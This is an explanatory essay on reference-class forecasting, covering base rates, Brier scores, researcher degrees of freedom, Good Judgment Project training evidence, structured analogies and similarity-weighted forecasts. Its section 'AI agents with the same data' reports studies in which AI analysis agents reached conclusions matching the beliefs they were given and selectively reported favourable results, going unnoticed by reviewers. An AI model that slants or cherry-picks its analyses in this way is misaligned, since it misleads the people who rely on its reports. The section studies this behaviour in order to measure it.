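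The evidence from mid-2019 was mixed. North Korea had resumed short-range launches in May, which might have been a step toward larger ones. But the US secretary of state said they did not break Kim's moratorium, as The Diplomat's *North Korea Confirms First Ballistic Missile Launch in Nearly 18 Months* (2019) reported. There was also reason to expect Pyongyang to wait, since it had given Washington until the end of the year to change its negotiating position, according to the Lowy Institute's *Why North Korea will not return to outright provocations*.

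One way to adjust a forecast for news is to multiply the *odds*, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a forecaster thinks the May launches doubled the odds, 13% becomes 23% and 39% becomes 56%. If the forecaster thinks the deadline halved them instead, the results are 7% and 24%. Two forecasters who agree on how much the news changes the odds can therefore still give very different forecasts because they started from different reference classes.

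Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. DW quoted Kim's 2018 statement that the country no longer needed tests of "intermediate and intercontinental range ballistic missiles", which helps explain why there had been no launches since. Someone who starts from the pause and then lowers the forecast because of the statement is counting much of the same information twice. There is a better case for lowering a forecast that starts from the record since 2012, though the statement did not mention medium-range missiles.

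### What happened

North Korea launched missiles on six days during the window, but all were short-range, so the answer was no. On 2 October, two days after the window closed, it launched a Pukguksong-3 from underwater near Wonsan. 38 North's *North Korea's New Pukguksong-3 Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile* (2019) estimated that the missile would have flown 1,900 to 2,000 km on a standard trajectory. CSIS's *DPRK Tests New Sub-launched Missile* also gives a range of 1,900 km, well above the threshold for medium range.

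The 13% forecast had a Brier score of 0.02, the 39% forecast 0.15 and the 96% forecast 0.92. If the window had been two days longer, the scores would have been 0.75, 0.37 and 0.002. A single outcome is weak evidence about which class was best, especially when two more days would have reversed it.

### The cost of a wrong base rate

The average cost of a poor choice is easier to work out. Suppose a forecaster says q on many questions and the event happens in a share p of them. The expected Brier score is

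p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term remains even if the forecaster says exactly p, so the wrong base rate adds (q − p)² to the average score. A forecaster who says 30% when the true frequency is 10% scores 0.13 on average instead of 0.09, a difference of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04. For comparison, the gap between the best AI model and the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update was 0.02.

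The Brier score squares errors, so an error of 40 percentage points adds four times the penalty of an error of 20. Forecasting 1% for an event that happens 5% of the time worsens the expected score by only 0.0016 compared with forecasting 5%, even though it understates the risk fivefold. A good Brier score therefore gives little assurance that a forecaster has estimated the risk of a rare disaster well.

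A less accurate forecast can still score better on a single question. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecaster who said 30% scores better than one who said 10%.

### A hidden degree of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call this sort of flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning undisclosed choices in collecting and analysing data. To demonstrate its effect, they played students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. By exploiting these choices, they obtained a statistically significant result that the Beatles song had made students nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates.

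They also simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. At the usual significance threshold, 5% should give a false positive. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures, or combine them, raised that to 9.5%. Allowing three more choices (collecting more data if the first result was not significant, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three conditions) raised it to 61%.

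Forecasters have similar freedom when they choose past cases. Someone who wants a forecast near 40% can start the North Korean record in 2012, and someone who wants one near 10% can start it in 2017. Either can write a sensible rationale without mentioning the other reference class. Readers can't infer the choice from the final number, since 13% could come from the current pause or from the whole record since 1984.

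Most people who use this freedom probably don't notice. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) regret the word "fishing" because it suggests that researchers try one analysis after another until something works. They think researchers more often run a single reasonable analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. For example, researchers who find an effect only in men could explain it by saying that men are more ideological, but if they had found it only in women, they could have said that women are more sensitive to context.

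Suppose three forecasters all publish 39% for North Korea. Anna calculated every row of the table and chose this row because her client wanted an alarming number. Ben calculated only this row, but he already thought a launch was likely and would have looked for another reference class if the answer had been 5%. Clara decided before counting that a leader's whole record is the best guide, and would have published whatever percentage it gave.

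Only Anna and Ben selected, Anna deliberately and Ben without noticing. Clara simply disagrees with people who prefer the current pause. A rule requiring forecasters to disclose every class they tried would expose Anna if she followed it, but Ben could truthfully report that he tried only one. Detecting his selection requires knowing what he would have done if the counts had been different.

Unlike researchers in psychology, forecasters are allowed to change the reference class in response to evidence. If North Korea had launched a medium-range missile in May 2019, giving the pause less weight would have been sensible. The choice of class becomes a problem when it is based on the answer the forecaster wants rather than on evidence about which cases are similar.

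### Reporting every defensible version

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposes that researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. A *specification curve* plots such results in order of size, with marks underneath showing the choices that produced each one. For North Korea, the curve would show seven defensible forecasts, from 8% to 46%. The largest jump, from 20% to 39%, comes with the switch to Kim's record since 2012.

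The median of such a curve depends on which versions are included. The median of the seven is 15%, but three of them use the current pause. Adding the Jeffreys versions of the two calculations since 2012 would raise the median to 20% without adding any evidence. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can selectively add or omit versions, and proposes asking many people to suggest them. The range of the curve is a better guide than its median, even if a forecaster has fixed the admissible set in advance.

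### AI agents with the same data

AI agents make it easy to try many versions of an analysis, and several 2026 studies show that agents can reach different conclusions from the same dataset. These studies concern statistical analysis, not the choice of reference classes, but both involve a series of defensible choices.

Some of the variation arises even when no one is trying to get a particular result. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models produced different output even between runs with identical settings. The study used one task and one dataset, and the models could not revise their code.

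In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents using four models run nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets. They gave some agents neutral instructions, told others that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and told others to look for support for it. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs. Among the runs that passed, agents pushed hardest to confirm the hypothesis supported it more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference by comparison.

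Beliefs had a clearer effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). The researchers gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

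The logs show that the gap arose after the first round, in which agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. Over later rounds they explored different kinds of models, and at the end they tended to report results that suited their beliefs. One agent accepted a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. Another saw an almost identical estimate, attributed it to differences between countries, and added more controls. The ten rounds may explain why belief mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' study, since each round gave the agents another chance to react to an unwelcome result.

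Reading the final reports would not have revealed much of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of 40 sampled reports. But the human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, so passing review is a loose standard.

Miao and colleagues propose an *m-value*, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. Of the human teams' analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. A forecaster could similarly compare a published base rate with the rates from many other defensible reference classes.

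The comparison covers only the listed choices, so it can miss others that affect the forecast. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents did not fit their fixed list of categories, and that one such decision changed a conclusion. The list of seven choices for North Korea could have similar gaps. For example, CSIS counts failed launches, and a forecaster who copied its totals would have accepted that decision without noticing.

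## Whether reference classes make human forecasters more accurate

Forecasting tournaments have produced evidence on two easily confused questions: whether forecasters do better with a reference class than without one, and whether they do better with a well-chosen class than with a poor one.

Suppose an event happens on 10% of one kind of question. A forecaster who relies on intuition says 40% each time, one who uses a crude reference class says 30%, and one who uses a better class says 10%. The intuitive forecaster's error adds 0.09 to the average Brier score, the crude class adds 0.04 and the better class adds nothing. A study that compared intuition with the crude class would find that reference classes help, but it would miss the further gain from choosing a better one. Using a reference class can also make forecasts less accurate than intuition. If the crude class had given 60%, it would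 have added 0.25.

Nearly all the tournament research concerns whether using any class helps.

### An hour of training

The main experiment took place in a forecasting tournament on world events that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won the tournament. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught them to use comparison classes and base rates, average several estimates, look for statistical models and watch for common biases.

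By the third year, the module had grown into ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The C stands for comparison classes. The rest of CHAMPS covers hunting for information, adjusting forecasts, using models, reviewing past errors and selecting questions. KNOW covers politics, including who holds power and which institutional rules matter.

| Season | Untrained forecasters' score | Trained forecasters' score | Improvement |
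|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, halving them converts them to the more common 0 to 1 scale.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the training worked, although the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. It is much weaker evidence for reference classes, which were only one part of the module. In the first year, the project gave another group "scenario training", which taught people to challenge assumptions, identify causes and imagine the best and worst cases. The listed steps of scenario training don't include comparison classes, yet that group improved by 11%, and the two kinds of training did not differ significantly in accuracy. The improvement may have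 come from the warnings about biases in both modules, or from people taking more care after an hour of any sensible instruction.

Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often. In 2013–14 they made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for the untrained group. The researchers attributed part of the benefit of training in that season and the first to these revisions. Someone who keeps up with the news can score well even after starting from a poor base rate.

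Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the training to win the tournament, not to find out which principle improved accuracy.

### The forecasters' own labels

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They ticked "comparison classes" for 580 of 6,714 explanations, and those forecasts scored 0.17 on average. The average was 0.37 when trained forecasters explained a forecast but ticked no box, and 0.49 when untrained forecasters explained one. When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes had a significant link to better accuracy.

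In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) counts this as strong evidence for the outside view. A superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed agreed that reference classes were perhaps the most important part of the training.

Reference classes may not have caused the striking difference in scores, because forecasters chose which questions to answer and when to tick the box. Base rates are easiest to find for questions about routine events, such as whether a government will survive another month, and these questions may be easier to forecast by any method. Better forecasters may also have ticked the box more often. The analysis treated every explanation as independent, even though one person could have written dozens.

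These averages look more like ordinary Brier scores, although Chang and colleagues describe them as standardised, which would adjust for the difficulty of each question. Standardised scores should average about zero, as they do elsewhere in the paper, but these are all well above zero.

The tags forecasters choose for their explanations can be misleading. The 88 explanations tagged "post-mortem analysis" had an average score of 1.04, about twice as bad as answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Reviewing past errors surely didn't cause this, since, as the researchers point out, people usually write post-mortems after getting something wrong. Forecasters may likewise use the "comparison classes" tag mostly on questions they would have forecast well anyway.

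### Finding reference classes in the text

In 2022, Karvetski and colleagues objected that the check-boxes recorded what forecasters said about their reasoning, not whether they had used a comparison class. They built a program to detect comparison classes in forecasters' rationales.

They took 100 questions from IARPA's 2019 tournament and picked two rationales for each, one with a comparison class and one without. Pairing the rationales by question kept the program from relying on words specific to a question's topic. If most of the examples with comparison classes had been about gold prices, for instance, it might have treated the word "gold" as a sign of a comparison class. The researchers trained a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on how often each word appeared. Words such as "year", "last", "average" and "below" were useful. For a new rationale, the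 program gives the probability that it contains a comparison class.

To check the program, one of the researchers graded more than 300 other rationales from 0 to 3 without seeing the program's scores. The correlation between the grades and the scores was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The scores therefore carried some real information about the rationales but contained many errors.

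Forecasters whose rationales scored higher were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18 among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's records. Squared, these correlations mean the scores account for about 3% and 10% of the differences in accuracy. In the project's fourth year, when both measures were available, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the check-boxes.

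Some of this may reflect effort. Among the online workers, the program's scores correlated above 0.7 with the length of the rationale, and length alone correlated at 0.12 with accuracy. The Good Judgment figure also pools untrained individuals with trained teams and superforecasters. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy and made people write more about past cases, so writing about past cases could correlate with accuracy even if it didn't improve accuracy itself.

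### Sixty patterns of reasoning

A program that counts words can't follow an argument, so Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to reanalyze the Good Judgment records. They kept 55,463 rationales, each at least ten words long and the forecaster's first on a yes-or-no question. The model scored each rationale for sixty patterns of reasoning, which the researchers call *Explanation Quality Markers*, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The analysis cost about $400.

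Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. People probably used a reference class in fewer than 19% of them, because the definition of statistical reasoning also covered basic statistics and models built from past data.

The researchers combined the patterns into one score with a regression that drops patterns that add little, and tested the score on data they hadn't used to fit the regression. The score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast relative to the crowd's, and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The seasonal figure is higher partly because luck averages out over many questions. GPT-4o might have been influenced by training data showing how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, so the researchers also tested the score on questions from 2025, after that data ended. The correlations were nearly as high, at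 0.16 and 0.46.

Three of the patterns are closest to the outside and inside views. The table shows their regression weights, along with those of two other patterns for comparison. A positive weight means the pattern was associated with better accuracy, after accounting for the other patterns in the regression.

| Pattern | What the model looked for | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
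|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | A comparison with another event or question | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical Reasoning | Past data, including base rates | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Inside View | Only the current case, with no precedents | 0 | −0.027 |
| Extreme Confidence | Claims that something will or won't happen | −0.019 | 0 |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | A probability that fits the written argument | 0.023 | 0.046 |

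The clearest result for the outside view is that people who habitually ignored precedent did worse over a season (−0.027). Statistical reasoning and analogies added almost nothing in the regression, but they may still be useful. Several patterns overlap, and if one already captures the benefit of looking at past cases, the regression will show little additional effect from the others. Taken one at a time, none of the analytical patterns, including these two, correlated negatively with accuracy.

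Karvetski, Huang and colleagues also ran the 2022 program on their 55,463 rationales. Its scores had a correlation of 0.28 with forecasters' accuracy over a season, but no more than 0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. The length of the rationales had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy over a season and almost none with the accuracy of single forecasts. Single forecasts are noisy, but the combined score still had a correlation of 0.19 with their accuracy. I think that people who write about past cases tend to be good forecasters, perhaps because they are diligent, but that the particular forecasts in which they do so are hardly better than the rest. The seasonal measure also rewards people for updating their forecasts, which diligent forecasters do more.

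An appendix to the 2026 study comes closest to a causal test. It compares 214 newcomers randomly assigned to training with 199 who received none. The trained group used more statistical reasoning, as intended, but the two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 and −0.13, where zero is average). With about 200 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Chang and colleagues found that training made a clearer difference for returning forecasters than for newcomers.

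### Weak forecasts are easier to spot than strong ones

The combined score was more useful for finding bad forecasts than excellent ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. Accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale between the lowest group and the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern was similar for forecasters, although their accuracy kept rising more noticeably toward the top than it did for individual forecasts.

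A client could therefore use the score to discard the worst rationales, but not to choose between two good ones. The weights also suggest that much of what the score detects is overconfidence, or a number that doesn't match the argument, rather than a missing base rate.

Experienced forecasters had rated some of the same rationales for usefulness and for how well they applied CHAMPS KNOW. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the combined score on the same rationales. Readers preferred long explanations, but forecasts with long explanations were no more accurate than those with short ones. On the 2025 questions, though, readers' ratings of how helpful a rationale was correlated slightly more strongly with the accuracy of single forecasts than the combined score did (0.19 against 0.16).

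AI scorers also agreed with each other more than people did. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score all the rationales again and measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two models reached 0.59 across all sixty patterns and more than 0.60 for statistical reasoning. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.24, though they had the vaguer task of judging overall quality.

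That agreement depends on how the models are prompted. When GPT-4o rescored a sample of 500 rationales on one pattern at a time instead of all sixty at once, its scores matched the earlier ones only 60% of the time. Even if two models always agreed that a rationale contained a base rate, that wouldn't show that the base rate was a good one.

### Whether the class was a good one

None of these studies measured whether forecasters had chosen an apt reference class. If one forecaster gave the household's kitchen 80% based on the builder's record, and another gave it 30% based on the record for old houses, both would tick the box for comparison classes. Both would probably also write words like "last" and "average", and both could get full marks for statistical reasoning.

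Chang and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of reference class can matter, in a footnote about the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises the share to 13%, and counting only countries in the Middle East raises it to 17%. The researchers argue that such low figures should have made analysts hesitate, which seems right. But an analyst could also have defended using the class of countries that had recently used chemical weapons, as Iraq had in the 1980s. That class looks like a closer match and would presumably have a much higher base rate. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, so using that class would have led the analyst further from the truth.

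Kokotajlo cites an earlier Tetlock tournament (1987 to 2003) in which simple rules that extrapolated each case's own recent trend beat all the human experts. This is better evidence about the choice of class, because the rules specified which past data to use. It doesn't show that people free to pick any class would pick an equally good one.

Karvetski and colleagues warn that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude reference class that groups cases that don't belong together, but they still expect the outside view to be more accurate over many questions. Three of them had competed in the 2019 tournament, where their team came fourth out of 36. Kokotajlo summarises Tetlock's advice as starting with the outside view and then adjusting for the particulars.

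Experienced forecasters can also go wrong with a method that looks rigorous. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman recalls estimating in September 2022 whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman listed ways Xi could leave the post, such as death, retirement or a coup, gave each a small probability and combined them. He arrived at a 72% chance that Xi would stay, while the crowd's forecast was 94%, and Xi did stay. Kahneman and Tversky's planners overlooked small hazards, whereas Hickman overestimated their combined probability, because it is easy to keep thinking of unlikely hazards and very hard to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

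Hickman's mistake came from breaking the question into parts, not from a misleading base rate. A count of how often leaders leave office within four months would have been a useful check. But Hickman would still have had to decide whether to count Chinese party leaders, autocrats in general or all heads of government, and the tournament studies don't show how to make that choice. To measure how much a better choice improves accuracy, researchers would need to give forecasters the same questions and vary which past cases they use or how they select them, as some experiments on analogies have done.

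## Methods for selecting and weighting past cases

Forecasters pick past cases and turn them into a forecast in several ways. The least formal is to ask experts for analogies in a questionnaire, and the most formal is to use programs that search decades of company accounts. The more formal methods rely less on judgment but need far more past cases.

### Structured analogies

People who forecast from an analogy often stop at the first one that seems to fit. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven, the British port it thought was the closest match. Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

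Green and Armstrong's method makes experts look for several analogies, and then takes the final forecast out of their hands.

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as they can.
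4. The expert rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10 and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator applies a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong's rule forecasts the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

One expert was asked about a hostile bid for a telecoms company and listed a bank takeover (similarity 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover was the most similar case, and its outcome most closely matched a takeover at about the original offer price, so that became the forecast. The method gives one outcome per expert, not a probability, though an administrator could count how many experts' analogies support each outcome.

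Green and Armstrong tested it on eight real conflicts, which they disguised where experts might recognise them. In one, nurses were threatening to strike over pay, and in another, two countries had moved troops to their border in a dispute over a dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes.

| How the forecast was made | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Picking an outcome at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
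| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| Outcome of the analogy rated most similar | 46% |
| Four other rules that used all the analogies | 39–40% |
| Most similar analogy, from experts who knew it first-hand and listed at least two | 60% |

The rule beat the experts partly because the experts' forecasts sometimes contradicted the analogies they had listed. In the 22 cases where this happened, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

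However, the comparison with unaided judgment overstates the method's advantage. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts at random, and they counted people who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any as unaided. All the "unaided" forecasts in the dam dispute, where the gap was widest (92% against 50%), came from such people. That gap could exist because people who know of similar cases understand such disputes better. Counting everyone who was asked for analogies lowers the share of correct forecasts from 46% to about 42%. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

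Experts who listed two or more analogies were right more often than those who listed one (56% against 38%), but the rules that used every analogy did worse than the rule that used only the closest. Perhaps searching for several analogies helps because experts find a closer match. With only eight conflicts, though, a difference of six percentage points between rules could easily be luck.

In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) also had students act out the parties' roles in these disputes and used the result as the forecast. Forecasts from role-playing were right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies.

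### Weighting cases by similarity

Green and Armstrong's rule uses only the closest past case, while *similarity-based forecasting* uses all the cases and gives the closer ones more weight. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested similarity-based forecasting on film revenues in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. In a separate study of private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies to sell later at a profit, they found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies the investor already knew.

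McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the private-equity experiment. A group at one firm forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps needed to reach its targets. The median forecast was about 50%. The group then filled in a table of similar kinds of investment, with the average return on each and how the current one compared in quality. Its forecast was more than double the return on the investments it considered most similar. McKinsey Quarterly doesn't report what the deal eventually returned, so its account is better evidence of optimism than of the reference class's accuracy.

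The film study did compare forecasts with results. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain that it covered 19 widely released films. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other features, and rated how similar it was to earlier films. The researchers then calculated

forecast = sum of (similarity × revenue) / sum of similarities.

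Suppose three earlier films made $40 million, $100 million and $200 million, and moviegoers rate their similarity to a new film at 8, 5 and 2. The similarity-weighted forecast is (320 + 500 + 400)/15, or about $81 million. A plain average would give $113 million, and using only the closest film would give $40 million.

On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. The moviegoers judge only how alike two films are, so an executive who loves a script has less opportunity to push the forecast up.

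Lovallo gives a different figure in a McKinsey interview, *How to take the ‘outside view’*. He says the average error was 25% when the researchers added similarity ratings to the usual regression variables, such as budget. For each film, they picked about 40 comparison films by genre, actors and story line. A studio head told Lovallo that his own forecasts were off by 100% on average, and that he normally used one comparison film and never more than two. He turned down a free trial of the method because he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen different films. The 25% is impressive, but the 100% was an offhand estimate, so comparing them doesn't show how much the studio would have gained.

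The forecaster still has to choose the comparison films and decide how quickly the weights fall as similarity declines. Squaring the ratings in the example lowers the forecast from $81 million to $63 million. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the past cases, so this method can never forecast a record. Lovallo advises teams to agree on the cases before they see the answer, for the same reason that forecasters should fix an admissible set in advance.

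### Choosing peer groups by their past performance

Similarity ratings depend on what the raters happen to notice. With enough records, a forecaster can instead test which features identify useful past cases. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2024), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, did this with the accounts of 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019.

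One method ranks companies from earlier years by a single feature, such as operating margin (the share of sales left as profit after running costs), and selects at least 20 that fall just above and just below the company in question. The forecast is the range of sales growth rates that these companies went on to achieve, with the frequency of each.

To score a feature, Theising and colleagues looked at where each company's actual growth fell within its reference class. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of companies should land in the slowest-growing tenth of their class, half in the slower half, and so on. They compared 336 versions for each forecast horizon, varying the feature, the size of the class and the number of years searched.

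The best features were changes in operating margin over several past years. For growth one year ahead, the best version's percentiles were off by only 0.17 percentage points on average. The usual practice of comparing a company with others in its industry did worst at horizons of one, three and five years. This is a useful warning because most people would think of industry first and could easily defend that choice in a rationale.

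But if growth rates stayed stable over time, a class containing every company would also pass this test, even though it would give the same forecast for a supermarket and a software start-up. The data also leave out companies that disappeared before the end of the forecast period. Only 3% disappeared within one year, but more than half did within ten, so the ten-year classes describe only the growth of companies that survived.

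Theising and colleagues suggest using the classes to check analysts' forecasts. The 15 analysts covering the manufacturer 3M expected growth slightly below the median of its class. The 43 covering Amazon expected between 14% and 23%, which only about one in four to one in eight companies in its class had achieved. Theising and colleagues say analysts should have good reasons for such optimism. Amazon's analysts evidently did, since its annual results show that sales grew by about 20% in 2019. One company can't discredit the method, but it shows why forecasters should question an unusual forecast rather than automatically correct it.

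Companies can resemble each other in more than their margins. In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, Theising (2024) matched companies on several features at once. Many of these features overlap, so Theising first used principal component analysis to condense them into a few combined measures. This improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon.

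Adding features can also make forecasts worse. Easton, Kapons and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, forecast a company's profits by finding past companies with similar recent profits. They divide profits by the company's market value, so that large and small companies are comparable, and put each year's figures on a common scale. The distance between two companies is then

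√[(difference in latest year)² + (difference in previous year)²].

The forecast is the median of what the 90 closest matches earned next, scaled back up to the company's size. Easton and colleagues chose the settings of two years and 90 matches using data from 1979 to 1995, then tested the method on data from 1998 to 2018. It was more accurate than several regression models and than assuming that profits would stay the same.

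Matching on longer histories or more features reduced accuracy. Each extra feature makes it harder to find companies that are close on all of them, so the matches on the most important feature get worse. Theising's condensed measures may have avoided much of this problem, although the two studies forecast different things and scored them differently. Easton and colleagues also found that industry was a poor guide to a company's closest matches. On average, only 16% of those matches came from the company's own industry, even when they divided the economy into just 12 industries.

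The method's forecasts were less reliable when the 90 matched cases had earned very different amounts, so a wide spread in earnings can serve as a warning. A base rate for yes-or-no events doesn't provide this warning, because it doesn't show how much the chances varied within the class.

### Pooling a narrow class with a broad one

A forecaster with a narrow class and a broad one that contains it doesn't have to choose between them, as the philosophers' rules would require. A standard way to combine them is

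forecast = (hits + k × broad rate) / (cases + k).

Here "cases" is the number of cases in the narrow class, and "hits" is the number of those cases in which the event happened. The number k sets how much weight the broad class gets.

Suppose three of a contractor's five bridges opened more than a year late, compared with 10% of all bridges. Based only on the contractor's record, the forecast for its next bridge would be 60%. With k = 20, the forecast is (3 + 20 × 0.1)/(5 + 20) = 5/25, or 20%. This is equivalent to adding 20 imaginary bridges, two of them late, to the contractor's record. As the real record grows, the imaginary bridges matter less. If the contractor had been late on 30 of 50 bridges, the same k would give 46%.

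Laplace's rule for small counts is the special case in which k is 2 and the broad rate is 50%. The formula also resembles the last step of Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, which moves an estimate toward the class average. In the formula, however, the estimate is a frequency, and it moves further when it is based on fewer cases.

The right k depends on how much contractors really differ. If they are all about equally punctual, three late bridges out of five were mostly bad luck, and k should be large. If some contractors are much worse than others, the record reveals more about this one, and k should be small. In the usual statistical model,

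k = broad rate × (1 − broad rate) / variance of the true rates − 1.

A forecaster can't observe the true rates but can estimate their variance from many contractors' records. Suppose 50 contractors have each built 20 bridges, and the variance of their late rates is 0.0086. Some of that variance is luck, since even equally punctual contractors would have different records after 20 bridges. Luck accounts for about 0.0043, which leaves 0.0043 for real differences between contractors. The formula gives k = 0.09/0.0043 − 1, or about 20.

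| Typical difference between a contractor's true rate and the average (standard deviation) | k | Forecast after 3 late bridges in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 99 | 12% |
| 6.5 percentage points | 20 | 20% |
| 15 percentage points | 3 | 41% |

A forecaster could also try several values of k on past bridges and keep the one with the best Brier score. Either way, the estimate assumes that this contractor is typical of the group and that its bridges are independent evidence. If one strike delayed all three bridges, they should get less weight.

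The forecaster still has to choose the broad class, and this choice is a hidden degree of freedom, as is the choice of k. The household waiting for its kitchen might find that its builder has fitted only one kitchen in an old house, and finished it late. If the broad class is kitchens in old houses, with an on-time rate of 30%, then k = 20 gives a 29% chance of finishing on time. If it is all the builder's jobs, with a rate of 80%, the same k gives 76%. The household's estimate still depends mostly on which class it chooses.

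### When past cases are scarce

All these methods need past outcomes to supply the base rate, and a few dozen cases may be enough for that. The more formal methods also use past outcomes to find out which features make cases similar, or what k should be, and this takes many more cases. Theising and colleagues required only 20 companies in each class, but they scored between 100,000 and 300,000 forecasts to compare the features that defined those classes.

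Wars, coups and new technologies rarely provide enough cases to test which features best identify the relevant ones. In 2004, Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, assembled 53 counterinsurgency campaigns to compare with the war in Iraq. McKinsey Quarterly notes that this took him little more than 36 hours, and argues from it that building a reference class is easier than companies think. The argument is fair, and 53 campaigns are enough for a rough base rate, but they are too few to test whether foreign support, terrain or type of government is the best way to pick the most relevant campaigns.

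The same shortage makes k hard to estimate. For the North Korean missile question, a forecaster could pool the three earlier long pauses (no hits) with all periods since 1984 (a rate of 13%). The forecast is 6% if k is 3 and 11% if k is 20. To estimate k, the forecaster would need many other groups of periods like these pauses, but one country's launch record doesn't contain them.

Formal methods also rely on the past resembling the present. Theising and colleagues' method works only if the link between a company's margins and its later growth stays roughly the same. That assumption is reasonable for thousands of companies selling ordinary products, but much less safe for North Korea's launches since 1984.

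Being able to find a reference class for a case doesn't show that the class predicts anything. Lovallo says in the McKinsey interview that he has never met a problem for which he couldn't find one, because one can always describe the case more abstractly. His example is EMI, the British music company that brought the CT scanner, a medical imaging machine, to market in the 1970s and lost money on it. He suggests comparing EMI's case with other new medical technologies and with companies entering a field for the first time, and says that the odds of success were low. But he chose those classes knowing that EMI had failed. An optimist in the 1970s could have pointed instead to inventors who held a patent on a machine that hospitals badly wanted.

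For events like these, forecasters usually have to rely on experts' analogies, which are also scarce. Mauboussin and Callahan (2023) argue in *Pattern Recognition* that analogies mislead because people can recall only a few and tend to notice superficial similarities instead of causes.

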